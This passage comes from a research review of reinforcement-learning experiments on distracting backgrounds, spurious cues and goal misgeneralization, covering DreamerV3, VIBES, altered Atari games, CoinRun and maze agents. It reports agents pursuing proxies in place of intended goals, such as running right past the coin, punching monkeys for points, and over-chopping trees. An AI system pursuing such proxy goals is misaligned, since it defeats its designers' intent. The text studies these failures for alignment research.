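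With either kind of video, the probes identified shape from StarWM's latent state with at least 99.8% accuracy at encoding and 99.6% after 15 imagined steps. The probe for background frames did no better than chance.

### Changing what the model reconstructs

The most direct way to test whether reconstruction causes the problem is to change only the image that the model is trained to reconstruct. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) does this with an agent called Segmentation Dreamer. The agent receives the full image, including the video, but its decoder is trained to reconstruct only the parts that people have marked as relevant, such as the robot's body.

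Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six Control Suite tasks with driving videos as distractions. Segmentation Dreamer, given exact masks from the simulator, performed about as well on most of these tasks as DreamerV3 did without distractions. Its input was just as distracting as DreamerV3's, so the reconstruction target must have caused much of DreamerV3's failure.

The method depends on people marking the right things. In Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot has to run fast, the agent scored lower than DreamerV3 did without distractions. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because their mask left out the ground, which matters for predicting what happens when a foot touches it.

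MuDreamer doesn't use this human guidance. Like MuZero, it learns its latent state by predicting rewards and values instead of images. It also predicts which action led from one image to the next. With driving videos, MuDreamer averaged 517.0 on the 20 tasks and scored 904.5 in Ball in Cup.

But an agent that relies on rewards to identify what matters has little to learn from when rewards are rare. With driving videos as distractors, MuDreamer scored 0 on a sparse-reward version of a task where the agent has to swing up a pole. Segmentation Dreamer learned that task under distraction, using masks from a segmentation program given only one marked example. The masks gave the model information that it couldn't yet get from rewards.

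### Bisimulation

VIBES, the agent that Freed and colleagues developed, uses a more general rule for what to keep. It comes from bisimulation, a way of grouping situations that are equivalent for the purpose of earning reward. If situations s and s′ are in the same group, then for every action a and every group G:

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a)

In other words, the action brings the same immediate reward from either situation and has the same probability of leading to each group. (If rewards are random, R stands for their probabilities.) A robot two steps from its dock is in an equivalent situation whether the television shows news or sports. A shut door in the robot's path puts its situation in a different group, because moving forward now has a different result.

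Putting every situation in its own group also satisfies the definition. The useful grouping has the fewest groups, because it discards everything that affects neither current nor future reward.

VIBES trains its world model to maximize the following sum over time:

log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

The last term requires the latent state z to predict the reward. The first two compare predictions of the next latent state from two networks. The dynamics model p uses only the previous latent state and action, while a second network, q, also uses all the earlier images and actions. If the latent state has lost information that helps to predict the next one, q predicts better than p and the score falls. The latent state therefore has to keep information that predicts reward now or will help to predict it later, but it doesn't have to describe the video.

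No term in this sum penalizes extra information either. VIBES discards distractors because its latent state has limited capacity, and Freed and colleagues have only experimental evidence that this works.

The researchers tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, using background videos that the agents hadn't seen in training. They also trained a version with the same architecture but which reconstructed images.

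| Task | DreamerV3 | VIBES architecture with reconstruction | VIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 103 | 144 | 844 |
| Reacher (touch a target with an arm) | 332 | 360 | 930 |
| Finger Spin (spin an object) | 33 | 347 | 670 |
| Cartpole (swing up a pole) | 339 | 543 | 696 |
| Cheetah Run | 309 | 469 | 489 |
| Walker Walk | 547 | 639 | 574 |
| Average | 277 | 417 | 701 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison. Removing reconstruction helped most in Ball in Cup and Reacher, where the reward depends on a small ball or target. It made little difference in Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, where the reward depends on the robot's much larger body. This pattern would be expected if reconstruction lets large parts of the image crowd out small ones, though Freed and colleagues do not settle why reconstruction does well on some tasks.

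A larger model can sometimes represent both the background and the task. In Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a faucet in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, which stays the same throughout an episode. DreamerV3 with 10.5 million parameters did about as well as VIBES with 3.3 million. A 0.7-million-parameter version of DreamerV3 scored 105 on the faucet task, compared with 851 for the 10.5-million-parameter version.

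The larger DreamerV3 hadn't learned to ignore the scenes. When the researchers took a latent state from the cube task and found its five nearest neighbors from other episodes, 40.9% of those neighbors came from the same scene, compared with 8.0% for VIBES and about 1.1% expected by chance. So a distractor can strongly influence the latent state without stopping the agent from learning the task.

### When a filter discards something useful

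A filter can also discard what the agent needs. In *AD3*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared driving videos with a distractor that looks much more like the intended object, a background copy of the robot replaying movements recorded earlier. The agent couldn't control the copy, which had no effect on reward.

The AD3 paper compares its method with the original Dreamer and three methods designed to ignore distractors. Dreamer did badly when the distractors were driving videos. When they were copies of the robot, Dreamer beat all three specialized methods and lost only to AD3.

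Wang and colleagues suggest that Dreamer did well because it is designed to encode everything in the image. Its latent state may have represented a useless second robot, but it also represented the one the agent controlled. TIA, one of the specialized methods, divides the latent state into relevant and irrelevant parts. If it puts the wrong robot in the relevant part, the policy loses the information it needs.

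AD3 distinguishes the robots by how they move. One network takes two successive images and the agent's action, and compresses the change that the action doesn't explain into a short code. A second network is trained to predict the next image's features from the current image's features, the agent's action and this code. The code therefore comes to represent what the distractor did, as if the distractor had taken an action. AD3 then trains one world model on the agent's actions and another on the codes, and the policy learns only in the first.

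When the researchers fed the agent's own actions to both models, the robots swapped places, and the one the agent controlled ended up in the part of the model that the policy ignored.

StarWM has a related weakness, because its attention favors things the agent controls directly. In Ball in Cup, the agent can move the ball only by pulling on it with the cup, and in Reacher, the target doesn't respond to the agent at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a version whose attention learns from reward.

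| Task and background | DreamerV3 | StarWM | StarWM with reward-trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, continuous video | 327 | 905 | 857 |
| Walker Walk, random frames | 517 | 851 | 873 |
| Ball in Cup, continuous video | 118 | 114 | 304 |
| Ball in Cup, random frames | 23 | 98 | 303 |
| Reacher, continuous video | 881 | 391 | 789 |
| Reacher, random frames | 450 | 690 | 657 |

StarWM greatly improved performance at walking but not at catching. In Reacher with continuous video, it did much worse than DreamerV3. Its training signal favored anything that stayed consistent within an episode, and the video was as consistent as the target. Attention trained on reward recovered most of the lost performance.

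DreamerV3's score of 881 in that test also shows that reconstruction doesn't always fail with moving backgrounds. DreamerV3 scored only 154 on Reacher in Burchi and Timofte's experiments, which used different videos and a third as much experience. How severe crowding out is probably depends on both the videos and the amount of experience.

VIBES carries a different risk because it keeps only the information that matters for one reward function. If the designers later reward the robot for turning off the television, a latent state that ignores the television will be useless for the new task until the world model learns to represent the television. For the same reason, if the designers discovered they had been rewarding the wrong thing, VIBES would retain less information than DreamerV3 for learning the corrected task.

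### Which claim the benchmarks test

These benchmarks can all test for crowding out, but they can't test for false attachment because none includes a distractor that correlates with reward during training and then stops correlating with it.

In NoisyShape, the reward is random, so nothing can predict it. In the natural-video tasks, the Distracting Control Suite and Realistic ManiSkill, the designers add the videos or indoor scenes independently of how well the agent is doing. AD3's copies of the robot replay old recordings, so their movements aren't consistently correlated with the current reward either.

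Choosing the videos at random prevents an association like the one with the lamp above the dock. A distractor's lack of effect on reward isn't enough to prevent it, since the lamp has no effect on reward either.

Some accidental correlations between background and reward remain. In StarWM's continuous-video tests on Walker Walk, each clip plays from its first frame, so the background reveals how much time has passed. The walker probably gets less reward at the start of an episode, while it is still finding its balance, than later. A critic could therefore learn to assign higher value to later background frames.

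But this would probably have little effect on the robot's behavior, because the robot can't control the video. If the critic adds 0.2 for a certain frame, it adds 0.2 to every plan the robot could follow at that moment, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. The mistake wouldn't show up in the robot's score, so an experiment on false attachment needs a distractor that the agent can approach, avoid or change.

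The closest thing to evidence comes from TD-MPC2, which did badly in Kim and colleagues' tests even though it doesn't reconstruct images. They speculate that chance correlations between distractors and reward add noise to credit assignment. But they didn't examine the critic's estimates, and TD-MPC2 could just as easily have done badly because its rewards and values were too weak a signal for learning what to represent.

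An experimenter could check for false attachment by freezing a trained agent and changing only the background while keeping the robot's pose the same. False attachment would show up as a rise in the critic's estimate for backgrounds that had happened to accompany high rewards in training.

Freed and colleagues ran a similar test on VIBES's latent states. They showed the agent the same Reacher movements in front of ten different videos, and the latent states barely changed. If the latent state contains no information about the background, the critic can't assign different values to different backgrounds. DreamerV3's latent states do contain this information, so DreamerV3 would be the more interesting agent to test.

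VIBES resists distraction from random videos, but it might not resist a cue that is correlated with reward. Freed and colleagues' proof that the best possible model yields a bisimulation assumes that the training data cover every history and action. If lamps and docks always appear together in the data, the model can predict rewards from either one, and limited capacity might lead it to discard the other.

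### What this means for predictions 1 and 3

Byrnes's first prediction is that an agent can value only what its world model represents. The distraction experiments support part of this prediction. Agents trained in ways that leave small objects out of the world model did badly when the reward depended on those objects, and agents trained to keep them often did well. The Segmentation Dreamer comparison is the strongest evidence because the agents differed only in what their models had to reconstruct. The evidence is still indirect, because none of these studies both tested whether the world model represented the ball in Ball in Cup and measured the critic's response to it.

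The prediction also implies that credit will go to some other concept when the intended one is missing, but these experiments give no sign of that. DreamerV3 scored about as low as random play in Ball in Cup, and its agents may have received too little reward for the critic to attach value to anything. The backgrounds couldn't serve as a reliable substitute because they didn't predict reward.

According to Prediction 3, credit goes to whatever the agent represents when reward arrives, and the first good predictor keeps it. An unrelated background never becomes a good predictor, because any value a video gains in a successful episode is lost when it appears in episodes that go badly. The benchmarks therefore don't test this prediction.

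DreamerV3 represented large or colorful features more reliably than small details, which suggests that those features might get credit for reward first. If a large lamp hung above a small dock, the latent state might contain only the lamp when the first rewards arrived, and the lamp would get all the credit. As in the earlier example with fog, the lamp would keep that credit even if the world model later learned to represent the dock.

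To test this, an experimenter could train one group of agents with large lamps and small docks, and another with the sizes reversed. Both groups would then face lamps and docks in separate rooms. The results would support Prediction 3 if each group went to the object that had been larger in its training, and if probes taken during training showed that the larger object entered the latent state first.

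## Spurious cues in altered Atari games

Unlike a random background video, a cue that accompanies reward throughout training gives an agent a reason to rely on it. In Atari's Pong, the opponent's paddle is such a cue. The computer moves it up and down to follow the ball, so the two are nearly always level, and an agent can play well by watching that paddle and ignoring the ball.

### The opponent that stops moving

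In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, a high-scoring agent could no longer catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an agent's choice, had not revealed this reliance. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that tracked the ball properly.

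A second test keeps the opponent's paddle visible and changes only how it moves. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this version, called Lazy Enemy, by overwriting values in the game's memory. After the opponent returns the ball, its paddle stays still until the agent hits the ball back. The ball follows the same rules as before.

The agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that trains an actor and a critic without a world model. Agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game isn't harder to learn.

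A stationary paddle with a moving ball is also unfamiliar, which might confuse an agent for other reasons. The best evidence against this explanation comes from agents that receive a list of objects and the distances between them instead of an image. When the researchers withheld the distance to the opponent's paddle during training, these agents no longer had the problem, so the paddle itself was the cause, at least for them.

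### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 altered versions of 17 games. Most changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance. It tested PPO, another actor-critic method (IMPALA), and four agents that learn a value for each action (DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN). None of the agents trained on the altered versions.

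They also recruited people online and analyzed results from 128 of them across 15 games. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The table gives average scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
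| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues measured each score from the level of random play. By this measure, PPO lost 85% of its Pong performance and IMPALA lost 10%, while people gained 55%. The other four agents also did much worse in Pong, where their scores fell by 18 to 37 points. IMPALA was the most robust of the six overall, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people played.

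People's scores rose in 13 of those games. The comparison favors them somewhat, because they always played the altered version last and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. The players were also beginners. In altered Pong, they did only slightly better than PPO, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The Pong scores bear on Byrnes's second prediction, that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. Two versions of PPO that received masks of the game's objects scored 18 and 19 in ordinary Pong, about the same as PPO with ordinary images. Against the lazy opponent, both scored 12. Agents that performed about equally well in training had therefore learned to rely on the opponent to very different degrees. But the three PPO agents in the *HackAtari* experiment, which differed only in their random seeds, all did badly against the lazy opponent,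 with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so that training method, at least, produced a bad solution every time.

### What the drops say about goals

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong result as goal misgeneralization, with following the opponent as the new goal. The result would meet the behavioral definition if the agent reliably lined up with the stationary paddle, but the published scores don't show whether it did. Blüml and colleagues instead say the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. On that account, the agent still tries to return the ball but looks for it in the wrong place. This is a loss of competence, like KataGo's misjudgment of encircled groups, and it's the more cautious reading of a score of −15.

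The Boxing result is a clearer case of lost competence. A PPO agent that received binary masks, which contain no color, scored about 96 with either color of boxer, so the agents that failed had probably stopped recognizing their own boxer. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, an agent's failure to cross once the cars stop isn't evidence that it learned a different goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents similarly seem to fail in the new maze because they memorized a route through the old one.

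In Kangaroo, agents did learn a different goal from the intended one, but the game's rewards caused this. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Agents learned to punch monkeys and neglect the joey, which is a failure of outer alignment. Removing the monkeys took away their main source of points, and they scored 0. That score is also weak evidence about generalization, because PPO agents trained without monkeys in the *HackAtari* experiment never learned to reach the joey and scored 0 too.

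### The missing test of world models

None of the agents in these experiments had a learned world model. Blüml and colleagues mention Dreamer only as related work. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. Most changes again lowered scores, but the team tested only PPO and left world models to future work. They also warn that some changes alter a game's objective or difficulty, so a lower score doesn't always mean that an agent relied on a shortcut.

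*VIGOR* (2026) tested DreamerV3 under changed conditions without retraining it. DreamerV3's performance fell sharply when the background, lighting or camera position changed a lot. But the tests used simulated control tasks, and the changes didn't separate a reward from a cue that had predicted it.

DreamerV3 might be especially prone to the Pong shortcut. Lu and colleagues found that the ball tends to disappear from its imagined games, and the opponent's paddle is larger and carries much of the same information. Testing DreamerV3 or MuZero against the lazy opponent would also help show whether the agent's goal has changed or it has lost competence. An experimenter could use a probe to read the ball's position from the latent state after the opponent stops. If the probe shows the ball level with the opponent's paddle, the agent has misjudged the situation. If the probe shows the ball in the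 correct position but the critic still assigns a high value to lining up with the opponent, the agent has learned to value a proxy.

### A light that follows a door

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) did test an agent with a learned world model, in a much simpler setting. The agent pulls a lever to open a door, which earns it a reward and turns on a light. A model that learns only from correlations can treat the light as a cause rather than a consequence.

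In the simulation, the door's state X and the light's state Z are numbers between −1 and 1. The agent's action changes X, and the other relationships are:

Z = X + noise

R = 0.1 − 0.1X² + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both equations. The reward R is highest when X is 0, and a perfect agent would earn about 20 over an episode of 200 steps.

Suppose a reward predictor uses the light and ignores the door, so it computes 0.1 − 0.1Z². If X is 0.4 and the light reads 0.5, the correct expected reward is 0.084 and the prediction is 0.075. The error of 0.009 is much smaller than the noise in the reward, so training does little to correct it. A predictor that mixes the two readings in any proportion would do almost as well.

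Caron and colleagues compared SAC, an actor-critic agent with no world model, with MBPO, which trains the same kind of agent largely on imagined rollouts. After training, they froze both policies and altered the light.

| Condition | SAC | MBPO |
|---|---|---|
| Light works normally | 18.61 | 18.64 |
| Light stuck at 0 | 17.64 | 16.96 |
| Light inverted (Z = −X + noise) | 9.61 | 1.30 |

The agent with the world model did worst. Caron and colleagues attribute this to MBPO relying on the false connection twice, in its policy and in the reward model that generates its imagined experience. A world model can therefore strengthen an agent's reliance on a spurious cue. However, the evidence comes from one small environment, and the reported intervals cover variation between test episodes, which may be smaller than the variation between training runs.

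The equations suggest that the agent lost competence, although the result looks like a change of goal because the model had learned to connect the light with reward. An agent that had come to value a light reading of 0 could still get that reading from the inverted light by moving the door to 0, and it would earn nearly the full reward. MBPO's score of 1.30 means that X was typically close to 1 or −1, so the agent achieved neither goal.

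A policy that uses the light to judge where the door is would fail in this way. Suppose it estimates X by weighting the light 0.75 and the door itself 0.25, then pushes the door back by that estimate. When X is 0.4, it pushes the door back by 0.4 if the light works, but by only 0.1 if the light is stuck at 0. If the light is inverted, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the policy pushes the door further away.

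### Learning which variable is the cause

To fix this, Caron and colleagues test whether the light helps predict reward once the door's state is known. It doesn't, so their causal agent removes the link between the light and reward from its world model and trains its policy on rollouts from the corrected model. The agent scored 19.06 with a working light and 19.05 with the light stuck at 0.

The method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the light and the reward. It also needs the light to sometimes fail to match the door, which the noise ensures here. If the two always matched, the agent would have to break the light to find out which one mattered.

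*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a program meant to recover the exact causal rules of an Atari game. COMET detects the objects on the screen and finds which cells of the game's memory hold their positions. It then searches for short equations that predict how those cells change, and a language model labels the variables. The data for each game came from a single episode of about 8,000 steps, played by a person.

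COMET recovered most of the rules for the ball and the agent's paddle in Pong, but it too learned a false rule for the opponent, that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The real rule compares the positions of the paddle and the ball, but COMET's search selected the simpler equation because it fit most of the data. Placing a downward-moving ball above the opponent's paddle would expose the mistake, since the real paddle would move up while COMET would predict that it moves down. Dillies and colleagues propose adding interventions of this kind.

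No agent was trained on the extracted rules, so COMET provides no evidence about goals. Its mistake is about the game's dynamics. A reliable correlation misled it even though it has access to the game's memory, which an agent learning from images doesn't.

### Correlations that an agent creates

In Pong, the opponent's program creates the spurious cue, but an agent's own habits can also create one. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that takes a direct corridor to fetch coffee and enters the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy, because it has learned to treat being in that room as a sign that somebody wants copies.

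Suau's main test case is a corridor with seven locations, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at location 2, collects a key at the left end and opens a door at the right end. Once it has learned this route, it always has the key when it passes location 3, so it can stop checking for the key. If an experimenter starts it at location 6 without the key, it tries to open the door anyway.

Suau argues that training on advantages reduces this problem. The advantage of an action is the return that follows it minus the critic's estimate for the situation. Suppose the critic sees only the agent's location, and the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time. These are the values for moving right at location 6:

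| Situation | Share of visits | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | About 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 |
| Doesn't have the key | About 0.1% | 0 | −0.994 |

If the agent trains on returns, every ordinary visit strongly reinforces moving right, and the rare visit without the key has no effect. If it trains on advantages, ordinary visits have almost no effect and the rare visit strongly discourages moving right. With unlimited data, both methods would change the policy in the same direction on average. The difference matters because agents learn from small batches, which may contain no visits without the key.

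In three small grid environments, agents trained on advantages did well when Suau forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on returns did badly. In one environment, the agent saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze. The agent trained on returns always took the top path for green and the bottom path for purple, so it could choose its moves from its position alone and largely ignored the signal after the first step. The agent trained on advantages kept using the signal and varied its path.

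Most versions of PPO cancel the benefit by rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. In a batch of only ordinary visits to location 6, this would raise the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33. Suau's agents trained this way failed when they were off their usual routes. The PPO agents in *JAXtari* also used rescaling, so their failures don't count against the argument.

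It's unclear how much of this applies to DreamerV3, which also trains its actor on advantages. Suau's proof assumes that returns depend on the full situation, including whether the agent has the key. DreamerV3's imagined returns can't depend on the key if its latent state omits it. But DreamerV3 and MuZero train on stored experience from many earlier policies, and Suau notes that such variety makes these false correlations less likely.

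The robot that brings back a copy competently completes the wrong task, so it would be an example of goal misgeneralization if the experiment were real. The corridor agent is better described as mistaken about its situation. When it starts at location 2, it still walks away from the door to fetch the key, so it hasn't simply come to value reaching the door. At location 6 it acts as if it had the key, because its policy depends on its location instead of on whether it has the key, and being at that location used to imply having it.

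## Maze and platform agents trained with a goal and a proxy together

Some researchers have built games specifically to separate a goal from a proxy. The two coincide throughout training and are separated in the test, which requires the same skills. Most of the altered Atari games weren't designed for this, so a low score in one often shows only that an agent has lost competence. The agents trained on the purpose-built games have no world model, so they serve as a comparison for agents like MuZero and DreamerV3.

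### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a platform game, one of the 16 Procgen games on which Anand and colleagues tested MuZero. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right end, then put the coin in random places.

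The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, so either goal fit the agents' experience, as in Byrnes's second prediction. But agents that started from different random weights all learned to go right, so which goal they learned wasn't random.

An agent that runs right will reach some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and its agent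 scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often if just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the test levels. When going right sometimes fails to bring the reward, training favors looking for the coin.

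A similar correction required more varied training in a maze game. The agent, a mouse, was trained with cheese always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. The agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

Agents can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the goal imperfectly in training. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some got stuck trying to reach the keys in the inventory display.

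All these agents had stopped learning before the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* also describes an agent that never stops learning. It gets rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. Early on, the agent chopped so slowly that speeding up always increased its reward. It got good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover.

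### The critic and the actor

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic and the actor separately. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

To find out whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far.

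A likely explanation is that training never required the critic and the actor to be consistent about what lies beyond the wall. The critic had to learn that a reward is close when the wall is close, and the actor had to learn that moving right is nearly always a good choice. Both were true in every training level.

Among agents with world models, DreamerV3 could have a critic that poorly predicts where its actor will go. MuZero uses its critic to search, so with a critic like the one described above, it might stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

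They also proposed a numerical way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. It compares the explanation that an agent is heading for a particular square with the explanation that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a simple grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random had a probability of about 7%. But the researchers generated these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

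### Color and shape as competing goals

An agent trained to reach an object with several features could learn to pursue any of them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with far more agents. They trained each agent with PPO to reach an object in a new 8-by-8 maze every episode. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

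The object could be black, red or blue, and its shape could be a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 combinations. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of each agent then trained on a second object, one of the eight that were red or black. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

Brown and Young tested the agents by putting two objects in the same maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if any. They added a new color, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair.

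Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they did. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted with 89.7% accuracy which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair, excluding near ties. This average covers 298 agents, including another 190 that Brown and Young trained with distractor objects in their mazes.

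Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect on what agents pursued later, and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black. But this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

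This may explain an apparent conflict with an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original color, in 89% of 102 trials. The thin line may be a weak shape cue, like the diamond. The two teams also used different networks, which could favor different features.

### What agents kept from earlier training

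Across all the agents trained on one object and then another, features of the first object kept much of their value. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had not needed either preference in the second stage.

The results differed when the two objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. In some cases, an agent's performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature it already pursued.

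The order of training mattered in these cases. Crosses often gained much less value if the red cross came second in training than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two objects had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it trained on, without examining the 4.8 million weights in its network. The method represents the agent with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them.

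In a simplified version, each color and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent reaches the object, if it is the only one in the maze, is:

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The simulated training raises P, but with a bonus for unpredictability that stops v from growing forever. The strength of the bonus is τ, and v settles at 1/τ. If v starts below that level, the object's two features share the shortfall:

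change in a feature's value = (k / sum of both k's) × (1/τ − v)

Here k is the feature's salience, or how fast it gains value. Brown and Young fitted the method to their agents and got a τ of 0.70, so v settles at 1.43. Salience was about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows what the simplified formula predicts if all values start at 0.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
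|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 0.81 when training on the red cross begins. The shortfall is therefore 0.63 instead of 1.43, and the cross gains less than half as much as it would have alone. Diamonds keep their value because they do not appear in the second stage.

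The full method also accounts for confusion between features, since training on one can raise or lower the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents.

The method closely resembles a theory of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their model, a cue such as a light or a tone gains strength V when a reward follows it:

change in V = αβ(λ − total V of all cues present)

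Here α is the salience of the cue, β is the learning rate for the reward, and λ is the maximum strength that the reward can support. All the cues present share one error, as the lamp and the dock did in the critic's TD update. A more salient cue gains more strength than the others, which psychologists call overshadowing. The shared error also explains blocking, which Byrnes relates to "Finders Keepers".

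Brown and Young compared their method with two versions of it, one that ignores training order and one that considers only the last object. The table shows how often each correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

| Version | Including runs that reached neither object | Excluding those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Ignores order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last object only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

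These figures come from the agents used to fit the method, but its errors were barely larger for training histories left out of the fit. Earlier training clearly matters, but the order matters much less overall, although the method may not fully capture the effects of order.

### Evidence for prediction 3

The red diamond and red cross are the best evidence so far for Byrnes's third prediction, that the first good predictor of reward keeps the credit. Red already predicted part of the reward, so the cross gained less value.

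Brown and Young found that how well the agents learned the second object's features depended on whether it shared one with the first object. This fits blocking better than a general decline in the ability to learn, a known problem when neural networks train on one task after another. A general decline should have held back learning of the second object's features with or without a shared feature.

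The blocking was only partial, perhaps because the agents never learned about red by itself. In the fog example, the robot at first saw only the lamp, but a red diamond also has a shape. The shape gets some of the credit for the reward, so red doesn't account for all of it. A closer test would first train agents on objects that share a color but vary in shape, and then fix the shape.

The lasting preference for blue diamonds is weaker evidence, because the second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds. Nothing contradicted the old values, so many kinds of learner would have kept them. The result does show that a preference can survive 3 million steps of training on something else, which counts somewhat against Pope and Belrose's argument that training will remove unneeded preferences.

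Brown and Young measured only the agents' behavior, while Byrnes's prediction is about the value function. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies, so the critics in these mazes may not have shown the same blocking as the agents' behavior did. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, although the many combinations of objects partly make up for that.

### Looking for the levels where the agent fails

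Adding a few randomly placed coins works if the designers already suspect that the agent is just moving right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested a way to find useful levels without knowing the proxy. An adversary program chooses the training levels by searching for those where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best return any policy could earn on a level minus the agent's return.

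Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the lamp and the dock are in different places in 1% of levels. A robot that always goes to the lamp loses at most 0.01 in average return, so ordinary training might never correct it. If an adversary gave the robot only that 1% of levels, its average regret could be as high as 1.

Minimax regret training looks for the policy π with the lowest regret under the worst mix of levels, Λ:

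minimize over π: [ maximum over Λ of regret(π, Λ) ]

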